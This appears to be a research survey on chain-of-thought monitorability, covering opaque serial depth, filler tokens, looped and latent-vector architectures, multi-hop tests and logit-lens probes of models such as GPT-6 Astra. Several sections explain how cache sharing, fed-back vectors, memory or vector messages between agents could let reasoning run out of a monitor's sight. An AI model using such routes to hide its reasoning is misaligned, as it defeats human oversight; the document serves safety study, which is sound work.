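Two models stand out from the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. But each run of the procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do dangerous reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which uses a form of attention that carries a running state from token to token. They think this makes the model somewhat harder to monitor, though probably less so than stacking layers to the same depth would.

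### What an upper limit leaves open

A limit of 11,662 operations rules out longer hidden chains in Gemma 3 27B, but the model may never run a useful chain of that length. A shallower circuit might compute the same function, and training may not have taught the model to use all the depth it has.

There is also no known way to convert a number of operations into the complexity of the plan they could produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results from complexity theory suggesting that shallow circuits can't solve some general planning problems, if widely believed conjectures are true. Those results concern problems of growing size, so a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular plan to sabotage a piece of code fits into 11,662 operations. Operations are an uneven measure, since 12,200 steps of NLS depth in DeepSeek-V4-Pro can go into rescaling a few numbers.

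Under the definition, text also counts as readable wherever someone has marked it readable. Reinforcement learning that makes the text less legible, the first threat on Korbak and colleagues' list, therefore doesn't change NLS depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing for this by replacing the chain of thought with a paraphrase. If the model relied only on what the words mean to people, it should do as well as before. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring this test but decided against it, partly because no one can run it before the model exists.

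### Loops and recurrence

The limits for Gemma hold because a forward pass goes through each layer once and only text returns to the first layer. Other designs change one or both of these conditions.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running the whole stack *k* times multiplies its depth by *k*. Running the stack twice would add as much depth as three to four years of growth at the rate Sheffield and colleagues project.

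*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, argues that depth from loops is no worse for monitoring than depth from additional layers. A 32-layer model that loops through its layers twice has about the same depth as a 64-layer model. The author is more worried about how easily a developer could increase the number of loops after training. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 when answering.

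So far, larger models have used fewer loops. An AI-written literature survey included in the post lists four loops for a model called Ouro and two for Loopie, the largest looped model it covers. In the technical report for Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model, two passes gave the best trade-off, since further passes made training much slower for hardly any gain. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, cites that report in arguing that looping is a tiny change to the architecture. Loops may also give a monitor something extra to read. Ouro can produce a token after any loop, and one reader of the LessWrong post found in experiments that more than 95 percent of its tokens were the same after every loop. A monitor could focus on the tokens that changed, though it couldn't tell from the change alone why it happened.

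Recurrent layers add depth by passing a running state from each token to the next. An unreadable path can then run along the text, one step per token, as well as up through the layers. In a model with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, such a path could take about 1,060 steps instead of 60. But some recurrent designs, including Mamba and the attention in Kimi-K3, use state updates that can be combined in parallel, so 1,000 updates can be combined in about ten rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count these designs as only moderately deeper, even if the computer processes the tokens one by one.

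Loops can support a much longer chain of computation if later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored in the KV cache. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a model that runs ten loops per token but has cache space for only five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored, so the next token's first loop reads results from the previous token's sixth. Each token can therefore extend the chain by about five loops, and 100 dots could allow a chain of about 500 loops, although the model runs only ten per token.

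In such a model, filler could support a long serial computation, which it can't do in an ordinary transformer. The computation would run through the cache while the text showed only a row of dots. The paper that introduced Huginn describes this kind of cache sharing and says that it makes the computation deeper than the loops alone would. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

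### Vectors in place of text, or alongside it

A latent reasoning model passes vectors from step to step. If no one can read these vectors, a model that takes 1,000 steps before it answers has 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass.

A full-bandwidth transformer still writes ordinary text, but it also feeds back the final vector behind each token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a standard model compresses this vector into one token, which can carry only about 17 bits. Their design combines the vector and the token before the next forward pass. The vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much each part of it is scaled up or down.

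Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no serial depth when the model generates text, which is true of the total depth. A model with 60 layers that generates 1,000 tokens can run a chain of 60,000 layers with or without the extra vector. In the standard model that chain has to run through the written tokens, but in theirs it can run through the vectors beside them. This raises the longest chain that avoids the text from 60 layers to 60,000, while the model still writes sentences that look like a chain of thought.

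Developers have a reason to adopt the design because it adds less than 1 percent to the computation in a forward pass, and the feedback can be left out until roughly the last quarter of training. Models with a billion parameters matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter chains of thought. Wang and colleagues had expected this because the model can keep intermediate results in the vectors instead of writing them out.

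Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, go further and let every layer read the outputs of its own and deeper layers at the previous token. This beat the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes tested, up to 4 billion parameters. At the largest size, average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks was 47.0 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for a standard model, with about 1.1 percent more computation per token. When they fed back only one layer's output, the best layer was somewhat below the top in both models tested. They attribute this to the top layer specialising in predicting the next token, which the model receives as text anyway. If so, the most useful vectors to feed back may be those that overlap least with what a monitor can read. These models are small, and the gains may not carry over to the largest ones.

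Memory can remove the limit if a model stores vectors, reads them back in a later conversation, works on them and stores the results. The hidden chain of computation can then grow with every use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that neither the size of the model nor the length of the text limits the depth in this case. The same would happen if a group of AI agents sent each other vectors. Memories and messages written in text don't add to the depth, because each one is a readable step.

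A vector that blends several tokens, such as 60 percent "cat" and 40 percent "dog", is harder to classify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call it readable, because its ingredients are ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because models never saw such blends in their early training. If a model reasons in 1,000 blended steps, its depth is therefore one forward pass under Brown-Cohen's rule and 1,000 times that under Sheffield's. Sheffield and colleagues also reject newly invented tokens with no link to human language, even though these are as discrete as words.

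### Text that changes all at once

Text diffusion models raise the same classification problem. They start with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revise the whole block until it stops changing, rather than writing from left to right. If each revision passes only tokens to the next, both groups count the drafts as readable, and additional revisions do not increase the depth.

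DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, also passes on a vector for each position. The vector is a blend of tokens, weighted by how probable the model thinks each one is. Engels and colleagues calculated the upper limit both ways, for a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
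| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes 48 revisions, the worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut it to about a third.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues cut the vectors down to a few tokens per position by keeping only those with a probability above 3 percent. This did not lower the model's scores on coding, maths and science tests, so the model evidently doesn't need any finer information in its vectors for those tests. In answers to 800 user prompts, more than 85 percent of the remaining tokens, even in the first revisions, were the final token for that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. These results are good evidence for the lower figure,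 but they don't prove that the unmodified vectors carry nothing else. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make future models much more opaque.

A monitor might need the drafts as well as the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so a reader of the final answer would never see it. In standard monitorability evaluations, however, the finished texts of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well.

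Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth. They doubt that methods for interpreting its vectors can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect these methods to work less well as models grow.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

In the most prominent case, outsiders can't calculate the depth. Around the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, meaning looped layers. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of the computation graph for its frontier models,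 including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Taken at face value, this rules out dozens of passes through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. It doesn't reveal how many layers Astra has or how often it runs them. The LessWrong post on Astra suggests three or four loops, but this is speculation. GPT-4 is also an old reference point, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They note that OpenAI measured lower monitorability in Astra than in its earlier models. They say greater depth could be part of the reason, but that the cause is unclear.

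MBaert objects that Pachocki didn't specify whether the depth was for one token or for a whole response. If Astra shared its cache across loops, its depth per token could be modest while the hidden chain grew with every token it wrote. There is no direct evidence that Astra does this. One reader replied that other OpenAI statements suggest no recurrence of this kind, and that the company would be close to lying if it were sharing the cache this way.

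MBaert also tested the models on long series of small calculations, with no written reasoning allowed. An unfinished note such as "think: b is now ..." followed each line, which gave the model room to compute without giving it any results. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model before its success rate fell to 50 percent, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes use statistical tricks to predict the answer without doing every step. All the models did worse on new versions of the test designed to prevent this, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

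The result doesn't show what architecture the model has. One of the new versions used only swaps, which a model can combine in parallel, so a model can score well without a long chain of sequential steps. Better training could also teach a model to use more of the depth it already has. MBaert concludes only that OpenAI's figure for depth is a poor guide to how many steps a model can do without writing them down.

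Companies could make such claims easier to check without publishing their designs. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a reference model whose architecture is public, measuring both the same way. GPT-4 couldn't serve as the reference model because OpenAI has never published its architecture. In a companion proposal, Redwood Research asks companies to give outside experts the unredacted results of their experiments on architecture and monitorability. The experts would also run their own tests and publish their findings without revealing trade secrets.

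## How much filler tokens help current models

An ordinary transformer can't use filler to run a longer chain of steps, but this limit doesn't determine how many more questions a given model will get right with filler. The standard test measures a model's accuracy with and without a fixed stretch of filler between the question and a cue such as "Answer:", after which the model must answer immediately. The filler uplift is the accuracy with filler minus the accuracy without it, in percentage points.

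Both prompts usually begin with a few solved examples, and in the filler prompt these contain filler too. To stop the model from reasoning in words, experimenters often *prefill* its reply, meaning they write the beginning, up to and including "Answer:", and let the model continue. Some companies don't allow this for their models, so experimenters can only ask the model not to reason in words and check afterwards whether it did.

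Tests in 2023 mostly found no benefit from filler tokens. According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of commercial models with rows of periods and saw no benefit. That same year, Sachan found no benefit in models other than GPT-4, which gained about 10 points on grade-school word problems but little or nothing on three other maths tasks. Greenblatt later found gains in models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

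### Four tasks on open-weight models

Brauer and colleagues used four kinds of question, each of which requires the model to find at least one hidden value. The simplest asks for one fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Another adds two facts, as in the example with iridium and bromine. The letter questions ask about the letters in a name that the model has to work out, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The last kind is a small system of equations with made-up variable names. For example, if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79? The model has to calculate 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, because it can't recall any of these numbers.

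| Accuracy without filler → with filler (percent) | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Two facts added together | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Letter in a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Filler helped most on the equations, the task that looks most serial. This is consistent with the theory, because the task takes only four small steps, which fit easily into 60 layers. DeepSeek V3 could already run a chain that long without filler, but it did so correctly only about one time in three.

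Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, and Brauer and colleagues suppressed its reasoning by prefilling an empty chain of thought. Its gains show that filler tokens can also help models that have learned to reason at length. The gains aren't universal among large open models, though. Qwen 3 480B, which has a similar design, rose from 43 to 47 percent on the letter questions and didn't gain on addition.

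On the two-fact questions, counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers from wrong to right. The net gain was small, so filler must also have turned many right answers wrong. Listing only the questions it helped with would make filler look much more useful than it is.

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet in order helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on the simplest task. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse, and Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler mainly has to avoid disrupting the model. As the filler got longer, the gains grew, levelled off and then shrank.

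The experimenters also asked Kimi K2.5 to write the filler itself. It complied in 71 percent of attempts, and in those its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 percent to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with 25 numbers. The gain with numbers is about as large as the gain from filler that the experimenters supplied.

### Thirteen models on the same two tests

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the same 1,000 problems in each of two tasks. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, a length they chose because most models could solve over 90 percent of three-digit problems without reasoning but couldn't solve five-digit ones. The other was nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, which equals 6. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, and each prompt included ten solved examples.

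| Model | Arithmetic without filler (percent) | Change with filler | Multiplication without filler (percent) | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
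| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

*\* The company does not allow prefilling.*

None of the seven open-weight models clearly gained on arithmetic, though four of them gained between 3 and 7 points on multiplication. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on this arithmetic but 15 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations, so a null result on one task is weak evidence about other tasks. GPT-5.5 already scored close to 100 percent on both tasks, so we can't tell from its results whether filler helps it on harder ones.

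Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. With 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GLM-5's 3.0-point loss on multiplication is weak evidence that filler hurts it. GPT-5.2's 3.0-point gain on arithmetic is no stronger evidence that filler helps.

The largest number in the table, 91.7 percent accuracy for Opus 4.6 when asked to count before answering, is also the least reliable. Baherwani and colleagues discarded about 90 percent of the outputs because they contained written reasoning, and calculated the accuracy from the rest. Models tend to break the rule against reasoning when problems are hard, so the remaining answers come mostly from easier problems.

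Baherwani and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with filler it wrote itself and with prefilled filler, which shows roughly how much discarding outputs can inflate the gain. When the model wrote its own filler, they had to discard about 60 percent of its outputs, and it scored 67.4 percent on the rest. When they prefilled the filler and "Answer:", it almost never reasoned in words, and it scored 57.0 percent. The true gain over its baseline of 45.8 percent was 11.2 points, and the selection alone would have made it look nearly twice as large. They flag the results for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 for this reason, and their abstract puts the largest gain from filler at 13 points, not 30.

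### Which filler, and in what prompt

A researcher who tests only one kind of filler can easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether filler helps a model. Counting filler didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but several of the other 16 kinds did. Every kind helped it count the variables in a short piece of code. No kind helped on nested arithmetic, probably because the model could solve so few of those problems in the first place.

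The number of solved examples in the prompt changed which kinds of filler helped. Without examples, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication. With five or ten examples, the kinds that had lowered accuracy the most gave the best results, and the ones that had helped fell behind. The average effect across all 17 kinds was small even when positive, peaking at about 3 points with two examples. With 20 examples and 100 filler tokens, the average was 0.1 points, with nine kinds above zero and eight below.

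Some filler can sharply lower a model's accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, where it scored 90.6 percent on multiplication. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised the score by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or fruits lowered it to zero. The model had started writing long texts instead of using the short answer format, and it did this even when animals made up only a quarter of the filler.

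The same model scored 99.3 percent on the same problems when run through a commercial service. The software setup alone, with no filler, changed the score by almost 9 points, which is more than most of the gains in the table. We can therefore learn little from comparing two models in that table, but comparing one model with and without filler under the same setup is much more reliable.

Claude Opus 4.5 was less fussy. Almost every kind of filler helped it and none hurt, with counting at the top. Baherwani and colleagues also varied the prompt, using the word "pause" over and over as filler:

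| Claude Opus 4.5, change from no filler | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Filler after the question | +8.9 | +6.7 |
| The same, with no mention of filler in the instructions | +9.0 | +5.9 |
| Filler before the question | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Model writes the filler itself | +10.2 | +7.7 |

Opus 4.5 still gained from filler without being told that it had extra room to think, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the gain. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the model works on the question at the filler positions. In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, however, a gain remained even when the filler couldn't attend to the question.

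### Repeating the question

Greenblatt's other method, repeating the problem, has been studied for longer in ordinary prompting. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested it on three sets of reading and trivia questions and found that it neither helped nor hurt the models of the time. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and found that repeating the whole prompt helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none when the models had to answer without reasoning. It made little difference when reasoning was switched on.

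Unlike dots, a repeated prompt lets the model use the end of the prompt to interpret the beginning, because even the early words in the second copy can attend to the whole prompt. The gain from repetition may therefore come partly from better reading, so it isn't a clean measure of how much a model can compute at tokens that carry no information. The paper also notes that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, so a chain of thought may already contain some of this benefit.

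### How filler compares with written reasoning

Filler is a poor substitute for a chain of thought. Baherwani and colleagues describe its gains as small next to those from written reasoning on the same problems. With filler, DeepSeek V3 still got 39 percent of Brauer and colleagues' equations wrong, although each needed only four steps of the kind people do on paper. Pfau and colleagues' small models came within two points of written reasoning on one task, but only after special training on a problem chosen to suit filler.

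Still, the gain in percentage points can understate how much filler helps a model that is already accurate without it. Filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication by 10.0 points, which eliminated about a third of its errors. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations, which eliminated a little over two fifths of its errors.

### Filler on GPT-6 Astra

The newest measurements are of GPT-6 Astra and come from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post from September 2026. It uses 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, which cover maths, science, puzzles, code and tasks related to AI safety. The team ran nine of them with filler, adding the numbers 1 to *N* after the question. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens on any of about 71,000 samples. The table shows accuracy corrected for lucky guesses.

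| Benchmark | Without filler (percent) | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 500 | *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1 | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4 | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 20.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Strategic scheming (numeric answers) | 92.5 | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

On competition maths, adding 500 filler numbers eliminated more than half of the errors Astra made without filler. This is strong evidence that filler still helps a leading model, because the test had nearly 900 questions and the gain grew steadily with filler length before levelling off. The evidence for a gain on GPQA is weaker, because the 95 percent interval is clearly above zero at only one of the five lengths tested.

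The scheming benchmark has only 106 questions, so the 14-point loss amounts to about 15 answers, but it was statistically clear at the three shortest filler lengths. It's hard to see why more room to compute would lower the score. Perhaps the filler numbers interfered with answers that were themselves numbers, though the team didn't test that.

Filler made essentially no difference on three other benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't help, because Astra already scored 99 percent or more on them. Astra gained about half a point on a decoding task, and the intervals on a 36-question benchmark were too wide to show whether filler helped. Astra scored between 30 and 80 percent on more than a dozen of the suite's benchmarks, but the team tried filler on only two of those, competition maths and the 36-question benchmark.

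Without filler, switching from GPT-5.5 to Astra raised accuracy on competition maths from 39 to 77 percent, a gain three times as large as the largest from filler. Performance without chain of thought may therefore matter more for monitoring than the gain from filler, because a model that can already solve a problem immediately doesn't need filler.

### Questions that need several facts in a row

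Multi-hop questions test more directly how many links (hops) in a chain of facts a model can follow without writing out the steps. For example, to name the last letter of Haryana's capital, a model must first find the capital. It can't easily prepare the second step in advance, because it would have to work out the last letter of every city that might be the capital.

Small models can barely answer two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models were given three people's birth years, told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3 percent they would get from guessing. Other wordings and kinds of two-hop question didn't change this.

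Larger models do better, but by less than their size might suggest. *ImplicitHop* (2026) covers 15 models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. On made-up networks, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models named a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 percent. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

Accuracy depends heavily on whether the model has to recall the facts or is given them in the prompt. With reasoning off, when the same three models had to recall real facts, accuracy was 37 to 64 percent at two hops and at most 12 percent from four hops on, although the models knew each individual fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models got at least 94 percent right up to three hops, but at six hops one scored 29 percent and the others scored at chance. Recall probably uses up some of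 the layers that a model would otherwise use to follow the chain, so a hop count means little without knowing whether the facts were in the prompt.

Brauer and colleagues report that, in Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent, though the model still got about two-thirds of them wrong.

Astra again looks like a step up. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions and put each of them at least 20 times to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with instructions to answer on the very first token. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

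| How the question identifies the city | Astra (percent correct) | Sol (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

By Subramani's rough summary, Astra manages four or five hops and Sol two or three when some of the facts are fairly rare. The test was informal and had few questions, and a model may have skipped some hops by association. Astra also scored 100 percent on the *Think Fast* lookup task with chains of up to ten links, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5. The questions Subramani invented can't have been in the training data, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for Astra's lead.

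### Measuring silent reasoning in human minutes

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, measured by how long the problem takes a person. Researchers estimate these human times and fit a curve to the model's success rate as problems get longer, which puts results from many tasks on one scale. *Think Fast* reports a horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a 95 percent interval from under a minute to about an hour. According to Subramani, earlier models had horizons of two or three minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about once a year.

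The method didn't give a reliable time horizon for Astra. The model scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks and did badly on some that take humans little time, such as sudoku, so its success rate hardly fell as problems got longer. Because the fitted curve was nearly flat, the crossing point that defines the horizon was nearly meaningless. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the estimated horizon was 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the set.

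The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's results barely varied, the estimate was 9.2 minutes. They think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

One reader objected that the upper end of this range comes from the assumption of zeros. Judging by the data, Astra might well solve half of a new set of two-to-four-hour problems, and the reader would conclude only that its horizon, if it has one, is above 8 minutes. The estimate does depend heavily on the choice of imaginary benchmarks. Its median is 1.6 hours with a single 32-hour benchmark and 13 minutes with twenty benchmarks starting at one hour.

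A much lower number is also defensible. The team could calculate a separate horizon for each of 16 benchmarks, and these ranged from 15 seconds on a number puzzle to 2.6 hours on a monitoring task, with a median of about 2 to 3 minutes. An appendix to the post suggests comparing this median with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. But the median excludes the benchmarks on which Astra improved to near-perfect scores, so it understates the progress.

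The accuracy figures don't have these problems. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points and a median of 12. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, it went from 28 to 92 percent. No-CoT performance therefore did jump, though no one can confidently express the gain in minutes. Minutes may also be the wrong unit, since Astra fails multi-hop questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

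Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the jump comes from size. OpenAI attributes it to a more intelligent model, according to Subramani, who thinks this explains nothing and leans towards looped layers, which would give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Raschka points out that a larger model could also do more before writing anything, so fewer written steps don't by themselves show that a model uses loops. The filler results don't distinguish between size and loops either, because every model in those comparisons differs from the others in training as well as size.

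### Growth with and without written reasoning

Horizons have grown faster when models are allowed to reason in text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, much faster than a no-CoT horizon that doubles once a year. If both trends held, a growing share of what models can do would depend on written reasoning, as the necessity argument requires.

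The two rates aren't directly comparable. The institute measured only cybersecurity and allowed each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas the no-CoT suite mixes school maths with crosswords and code. The institute's figure is also based on an 80 percent success rate, not 50 percent. This difference matters a lot for Astra, whose 80 percent horizon without written reasoning is only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included. The faster rate is also uncertain, because the institute's estimate was still 8 months in November 2025.

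Astra may also have exceeded the slower trend of one doubling a year. Going from 3 minutes to 19 takes more than two and a half doublings, which at that rate would have taken until well after Astra's release. Measuring the increase accurately would require problems that take people several hours but have answers short enough to give immediately, and nobody has yet tested Astra on these.

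## What happens at filler positions, and whether it can be read from inside

Accuracy scores can show that filler changes a model's answers, but not what the model computes at the filler positions. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors, which outsiders can do only when the weights are public. Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and found that the filler positions held intermediate results that affect the answer. Baherwani and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B and found a case where filler helped even though it couldn't have held any such results.

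### One sum, layer by layer

Brauer and colleagues' main tool is the logit lens. A model's last step turns the top layer's vector into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from a lower layer, as if that layer were the last. If the most probable number at a certain dot and layer is 77, the vector there resembles one that would make the model write "77".

They ran 1,000 questions about the sum of two atomic numbers through DeepSeek V3, each followed by ten dots. For every layer and position, they counted how often the most probable number was the first atomic number, the second or the total. The table shows the position where each count was highest for the 244 questions that the model answered correctly, using iridium plus bromine as the example.

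| Value | Example | Where the lens finds it most often | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 77 | The label "Filler:" just before the dots, layer 50 | 79% |
| Second atomic number | 35 | One of the dots, layer 51 | 58% |
| Total | 112 | The position where the answer forms, layer 59 | 89% |

The first atomic number typically appears at the start of the filler and the second further along. The total appears only in the last layers, just before the answer. Without filler, the lens still shows the total at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers are fainter and not clearly separated.

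Attention weights suggest that filler dots can carry information from the question to the answer, largely replacing the direct route. Brauer and colleagues measured these weights on the simpler task of adding a number to one fact. With or without filler, the answer position gives 70 to 90 percent of its attention to the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8 percent, at layer 40. With filler, that drops to 3 or 4 percent, while ten dots receive 13 percent and 100 dots receive 18 percent. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots.

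When DeepSeek V3 gets the sum wrong, both atomic numbers are usually still present at the filler positions, but the total rarely is. The total was among the two strongest numbers in 22 percent of the correct cases and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Kimi K2 shows the same pattern, so both models seem to fail mostly at addition rather than at recall. On questions about capital cities, by contrast, the name of the capital is itself harder to find when the answer is wrong.

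The addition may fail because the model recalls the facts too late. In an experiment cited by Brauer and colleagues, Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a late layer back to an early one and corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers to two-hop questions. If DeepSeek V3 recalls an atomic number only around layer 50, it has about ten layers left to add it. But the logit lens works poorly in early layers, so the model may have the number well before the lens shows it.

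### One forward pass over many positions

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the dots hide a derivation that the model would otherwise write out, using their systems of equations. Solving one of these means starting from 50, doubling it to 100, subtracting 21 to get 79, doubling that to 158 and subtracting 29 to get 129. They applied the logit lens to 500 such problems with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning.

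Without filler, the model does all the steps at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the final answer near the top. With dots as filler, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but are spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it, so the steps follow one another along the text.

The pattern at the dots resembles the model's usual single forward pass, repeated across more positions. A hidden derivation should instead look like the written one, with 100 at the first few dots, 79 at the next few and so on. The observed pattern fits the architecture, in which a fixed dot cannot carry a result back to the first layer. In the atomic number task, the two facts appear at different dots, but neither depends on the other, so the model can look them up in parallel.

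The comparison is visual and covers only one task. Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the model uses a different algorithm when it writes its steps down.

### Transplanting the filler between questions

To test whether the model uses the numbers at the dots or only produces them as by-products, Brauer and colleagues moved the contents of the filler from one question to another. For example, one question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and another asks for that of iridium plus 62, which is 139. The model processes both, each with 100 dots. The experimenters then replace the keys and values stored at the silicon question's dots with those from the iridium question, and let the model answer the silicon question. If the dots held nothing specific to the question, the swap would not make 139 more likely.

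For each of several tasks, the table shows where the other question's answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens before and after the transplant, and how often the model gave that answer.

| Task | Pairs | Rank before → after | Complete swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, only the first differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
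| Two facts, only the second differs, 50 dots | 436 | 90 → 32 | 2.8% |

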